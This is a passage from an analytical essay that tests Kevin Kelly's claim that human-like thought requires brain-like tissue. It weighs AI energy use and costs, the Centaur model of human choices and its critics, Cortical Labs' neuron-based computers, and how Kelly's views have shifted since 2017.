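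This is some way beyond human-level work in Kelly's own terms, and it was done without emulating a mathematician. But research mathematics is unusually suited to machines, because a system can find out quickly and cheaply whether it has succeeded. Architecture and animation have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. This difference probably helps explain why AI can solve famous problems in mathematics and still fail most of the freelance projects.

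### Energy per answer

The brain's great advantage is energy, and Google has published a measurement that allows a comparison. Elsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. They counted the AI chips, the computers that feed them, machines kept idle as a reserve, and cooling. In joules:

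- One prompt uses 0.24 × 3,600 = 864 joules.
- At 17 watts, a brain uses that much in 864 ÷ 17 ≈ 51 seconds.
- At 20 watts, a rounder figure that people often quote, it takes about 43 seconds.

A person would need far longer than 51 seconds to write many of such an assistant's answers, and could not write some of them at all, so silicon can already use less energy than a brain for short questions. The brain also needs a body, which raises the total power roughly fivefold. Google reported that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so the figure may be out of date. The figure also describes ordinary chat, whereas agents on long tasks read and write far more text.

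The average project in the Remote Labor Index takes a freelancer 28.9 hours. In that time, a brain uses about 0.49 kilowatt-hours, as much as 2,000 median Gemini prompts. An agent is less efficient than the freelancer's brain if it needs more energy than this to finish the job, which seems likely for many projects.

Thagard and Chirimuuta are right that silicon uses energy differently from a brain, but the difference has little effect on the price. Half a kilowatt-hour of electricity costs about five cents, and the freelancer charges $633. Even an agent that used 100 times as much energy as the brain would add only $5 to the bill. The chips are the larger expense. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Five years of operation would cost $4.5 billion, less than an eighth of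 the initial outlay.

### What the best systems cost

Kelly's case is stronger when judged by the cost of the most capable systems rather than the price of reaching a fixed standard. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, even as the price of any given score fell. Newer models are often larger and produce much longer reasoning before they answer. Running some of them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, cost thousands of dollars.

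In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over an eight-hour day, that is $300 an hour, almost 14 times what the freelancers earned. At $3 an hour, $2,400 would rent 800 hours of H100 chip time. The chips would use 560 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for nearly four years.

For this money, the researchers still have to do much of the work themselves. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard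 it expects of an employee.

Making the models is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This covers training models and running them for customers. Training is a one-off cost, like mapping a brain, and the company can spread it over everyone who uses the model. Even so, current prices may not be enough to recover it. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that investors' money is subsidising the low prices, and that adding AI companies' losses would make the fall in prices look much slower.

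Companies are paying for human-level work in silicon, so none of this supports the claim that it costs more than anyone will pay. It suggests that the newest abilities will be expensive when they first appear, but how long they stay expensive is harder to predict. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. A year from now, the work that an OpenAI researcher currently gets from $2,400 of AI would cost about $185 at their average rate of 13-fold, or about $1,440 at the 40% annual decline in Zhu's index.

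## Whether human-like thought needs brain-like tissue

Those prices don't test Kelly's claim that only brain-like living tissue will produce very human-like thought, because a model could do a freelancer's job for a few dollars and still think nothing like a freelancer. Testing the claim requires a way to judge how human-like a system's thinking is. The system might resemble people in its answers and mistakes, in the internal processing that produces them, or in its experiences.

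In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence "outwardly familiar" if it acts like us on tasks that require intelligence, and "inwardly familiar" if it does so through the same cognitive mechanisms. Turing's imitation game measures only outward familiarity. Kelly wrote about thought processes, so his claim concerns inward familiarity, which is much harder to measure. Most of the evidence is about answers and errors rather than the mechanisms that produce them.

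Experience is harder still, though Kelly's 2017 claim doesn't depend on it. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) quotes at length from an essay in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness has a biological basis and suggests that it depends on life rather than on information processing. Seth points out that a brain has no sharp division between software and hardware. He adds that an algorithm stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, whereas a living body has to resist decay continuously. Kelly made a similar complaint about theories of computation that ignore time. Seth also traces moods, and the basic feeling of being alive, to the brain's regulation of the body. One reader of Gardels's article agreed that brains don't sharply separate software from hardware but saw no reason why consciousness should require this. Even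 if Seth is right, a silicon system might still reason as people do without feeling anything.

### A model trained on human choices

Centaur is the best-known attempt to make a language model behave like a person in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on text transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made over 10 million choices. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and planning. The training left the model's original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of their number. It took about five days on one chip.

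The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Before each choice, Centaur read the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, then gave a probability for each possible response. Its score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it had given to what the person actually did, so lower is better. Taking *e* to the power of minus the score turns it back into a typical probability:

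| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' models, each made for one kind of task | 0.56 | 57% |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on tasks outside its training. One was a familiar experiment with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another was logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. On the reasoning task, Centaur gave people's answers a typical probability of 19%, compared with Llama's 15%, but it still predicted individual answers poorly.

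Predicting the next choice is easier when the model can see all the previous ones, so Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In a game with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. It also tried the less familiar machine about as often as people do, which many language models don't.

They then compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. In the standard version, the player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other, and may find treasure there. If a ship makes an unusual trip and the player finds treasure, someone who just repeats successful choices will pick the same ship again, but a planner will switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet. Most people do some of each, and Centaur's simulated players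 showed a similar range. The people in the scanner played versions with magic carpets or an abstract story instead of spaceships, neither of which was in Centaur's training data. The researchers used the model's internal activity at each moment to predict activity across the brain, and Centaur's predictions were more accurate than Llama's. In a second set of scans, of five people reading 1,000 sentences each, the improvement was barely detectable.

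### The case against Centaur

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) accuses Centaur's makers of an "ascription fallacy", which means taking human-level results as a sign of human-like mechanisms. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so its agreement with them is expected, and many different mechanisms could produce the same choices. Its match with brain scans is not conclusive either, because a model and a brain following the same game both have to keep track of the same choices and rewards.

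Da Pelo and colleagues also tested other leading language models on the two-step task, giving them a description of how it works but no special training on it. These models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the extra training could also match the brain scans closely. These results weaken the case that Centaur has learned something special about the human mind. They don't help Kelly much, though, because they show that ordinary silicon models can resemble people outwardly without being trained to.

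In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the instructions given to Centaur to test whether it understood the tasks or exploited superficial statistical cues. Such cues are easy to find in this kind of data. For example, a participant who has pressed the same button ten times will probably press it again, and a model can predict that without information about what the button does. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur's fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions.

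*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, describing Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that the same method would work on almost any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted an artificial player with only 35% accuracy, compared with 64% for human players. But the people in the original study had the same difficulty, and Centaur was trained on human behaviour, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on artificial players would perform.

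Science (2025) reported that critics complain Centaur recalls more digits than people can and responds faster than they do. People can usually repeat about seven digits. A model without this limit probably stores digits differently from people, even if it accurately predicts their choices between slot machines.

### Strange patterns of strength and error

Other language models also depart from human behaviour in simple games. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) used a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 does best by asking for 19, one who expects 19 does best by asking for 18, and so on. People tend to stop after two or three steps, so their requests show how far ahead they reason. Nearly all the advanced approaches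 tested failed to reproduce the human pattern of requests.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with errors that few people would make. They discuss image classifiers, programs that label the objects in pictures. A change too small for a person to notice can make such a program give an absurd label. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, whereas critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. So the program may be using a sensible method that differs from ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

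All this supports Kelly's expectation that AI on silicon would have unhuman minds, but it is weaker support for his explanation that the material is the cause.

### Silicon is only one of the differences

Chilson and Schwitzgebel list AI's architecture, environment, goals and inorganic substrate together as reasons it is so strange. A language model also learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It has no childhood or bodily needs, and a company trains it to be a helpful assistant before release. Any of these differences could make it think differently from a person. To show that silicon is responsible, researchers would have to compare two systems that differ only in material, and nobody has built such a pair.

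Partial comparisons mostly suggest that the material is not the obstacle. Llama and Centaur run on the same kind of chip and share nearly all their parameters, yet five days of training on human choices made Centaur behave noticeably more like people. A model can therefore become more human-like without a change in material, but this doesn't show that training could close the whole gap.

Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and a model gives nearly the same answers on all of them. The chips round numbers slightly differently, which can occasionally change a word. We would expect this if the program determined the thinking and the hardware determined only its speed and cost. Kelly could reply that all these chips are made of silicon.

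Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that octopus intelligence is less familiar to us than dog intelligence, because octopuses evolved in a very different environment and have a very different cognitive architecture. Since octopuses also think with living neurons, wet tissue is not enough for human-like thought, and the way the tissue is organised must matter a great deal. Wet tissue could still be necessary, as Kelly claims, but he would need to identify something that neurons do and silicon can't affordably copy. This is again the issue of Chirimuuta's practical medium dependence, and how much biological detail thinking requires is still an open question.

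### Computers made of living neurons

Kelly predicted that grown neurons, or wetware, would think more like people but would cost more than they were worth. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, has since built computers that begin to test both predictions.

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company described DishBrain, a layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered in electrodes, which they connected to the video game *Pong*. Electrical pulses showed the neurons where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, regular pulse after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The researchers expected the neurons to change their activity to avoid unpredictable input, and rallies did get longer within about five minutes of play. In later work, the company's researchers found that the cultures improved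 more than standard learning programs when both had the same small amount of practice. Humans are also good at learning from little experience, so this result slightly supports Kelly's argument.

The company began selling a version called the CL1 in 2025. It costs about $35,000, holds around 800,000 human neurons and keeps them alive for up to six months. In early 2026, the company showed neurons on a CL1 playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. They did better than random play but much worse than a good human player.

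These results provide almost no evidence about whether wet computers think like people. A CL1 has fewer neurons than a honeybee, which has about a million and would not be a suitable test of Kelly's prediction. Silicon can also play *Pong* at the poor level seen here. A fair test would need a culture large and organised enough to reason or use language, and a silicon network with the same design and training to compare it with.

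Kelly's prediction about cost looks better so far. If a CL1 lasted only as long as its first batch of cells, it would cost about $8 an hour, compared with $3 to rent an H100 chip that can run a capable language model. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, as many as 107,500 CL1s, which would cost $3.8 billion at list price. Running the silicon simulation of point neurons for six months, at $20,000 an hour, would cost about $88 million. This comparison is unfair to the CL1, a laboratory instrument made in small numbers that its owner can refill with new cells. But linking 100,000 dishes of neurons would not produce a brain either, so human-like wetware could just as well cost more.

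Kelly's remark that it would be easier to make a human has a precedent in a 1945 joke by the scientists Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, which Da Pelo and colleagues quote. They joked that the best model of a cat is another cat, or better still the same cat, but this applies only to exact copies.

### What Kelly has written since

Kelly still holds that AI will not think like people, and he now says so more strongly. In 2017, he made an exception for machines built from brain-like tissue. He makes no such exception in *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (The Technium, 2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024. He writes that "not one" of the many species of AI will think like a human, and that this is their chief benefit. He argues that human intelligence occupies a tiny spot at the edge of a vast space of possible minds, so almost any other mind will be alien to us, and he doesn't mention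 silicon as the reason.

His explanation of what machines lack has changed more. The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition* compares intelligence to a chemical compound whose elements, such as long-term memory, spatial awareness and deduction, are mixed differently in each species. In an interview, Every's *How to Predict the Future Like Kevin Kelly*, he mentions a computer that Danny Hillis built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, and says that such an element "could be agnostic to the actual platform". The remark is tentative and concerns single elements, so he might still think that the whole human mixture needs a brain, but it is far from the claim that equivalent thinking requires equivalent substrates.

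Kelly (2026) names three ingredients that together could make "something like a human intelligence". He thinks language models already greatly exceed people in the first, book knowledge and reasoning. They lack enough of the second, world sense, which is the grasp of how physical objects behave. They also lack the third, continuous learning, so a model that a user corrects today will repeat the mistake tomorrow. He calls this a major reason why AI agents had not replaced human workers. He says "we lack the software genius" to install continuous learning at scale, and he leaves open whether it will take a new kind of model. In 2017 he thought the obstacle to human-like thought was material, but here he treats it as mainly a software problem. He adds that a lasting memory would take a lot of computing.

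Kelly's 2017 essay was about the cost of emulating a brain. In the memo, he says instead that AI companies don't charge what their services really cost, and that exponentially more data and computing bring only modest improvements in reasoning. He is right that steady gains take exponentially more computing. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount of capability, about 0.39 units. But he is wrong to call this input "the only exponential in AI", because the price of a given result has also been falling exponentially.

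Kelly still considers the body important, but he no longer thinks it has to be alive. In 2017, his example was the human gut. *The Emergent Self Loop*, published on The Technium in May 2026, describes about ten hours of conversation with Claude, after which Kelly believed that there was "something there" that other machines lack. He lists memory, embodiment and stakes as the developments that could bring fuller kinds of selfhood, and says a robot, a self-driving car or even a character in a simulated world could count as embodied.

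Kelly went further in June in The Technium's *Conscious or Not* (2026), which replies to Seth and to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that today's language models are not conscious. Kelly argues that the boundary between living and technological systems is blurred, so people should expect to be able to synthesise anything found in nature, including consciousness. He credits language with much of human self-awareness and thinks it gives language models some of the same ingredients. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2017 essay, because a synthetic mind could have an unhuman kind of consciousness or be made of wet tissue, though the machine in which he suspects a trace of selfhood runs on silicon.

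By the autumn, Kelly was discussing the future of AI more broadly. Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) describes a conversation in which he said that a singularity, a change that reorganises all of society, is visible only in retrospect, and made fun of the idea that AI must bring either heaven or extinction. In October, *La nueva explosión cámbrica de Kevin Kelly* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog La Máquina de Von Neumann, discussed another of his articles. The post's title compares the arrival of AI to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago.

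Kelly has not retracted the claim about wet tissue, but none of his five essays from the memo to *Conscious or Not* repeats it or the argument from real time that led him to it. He still predicts that machines will think differently from people, but now attributes the difference to the mixture of abilities that engineers give the machines.
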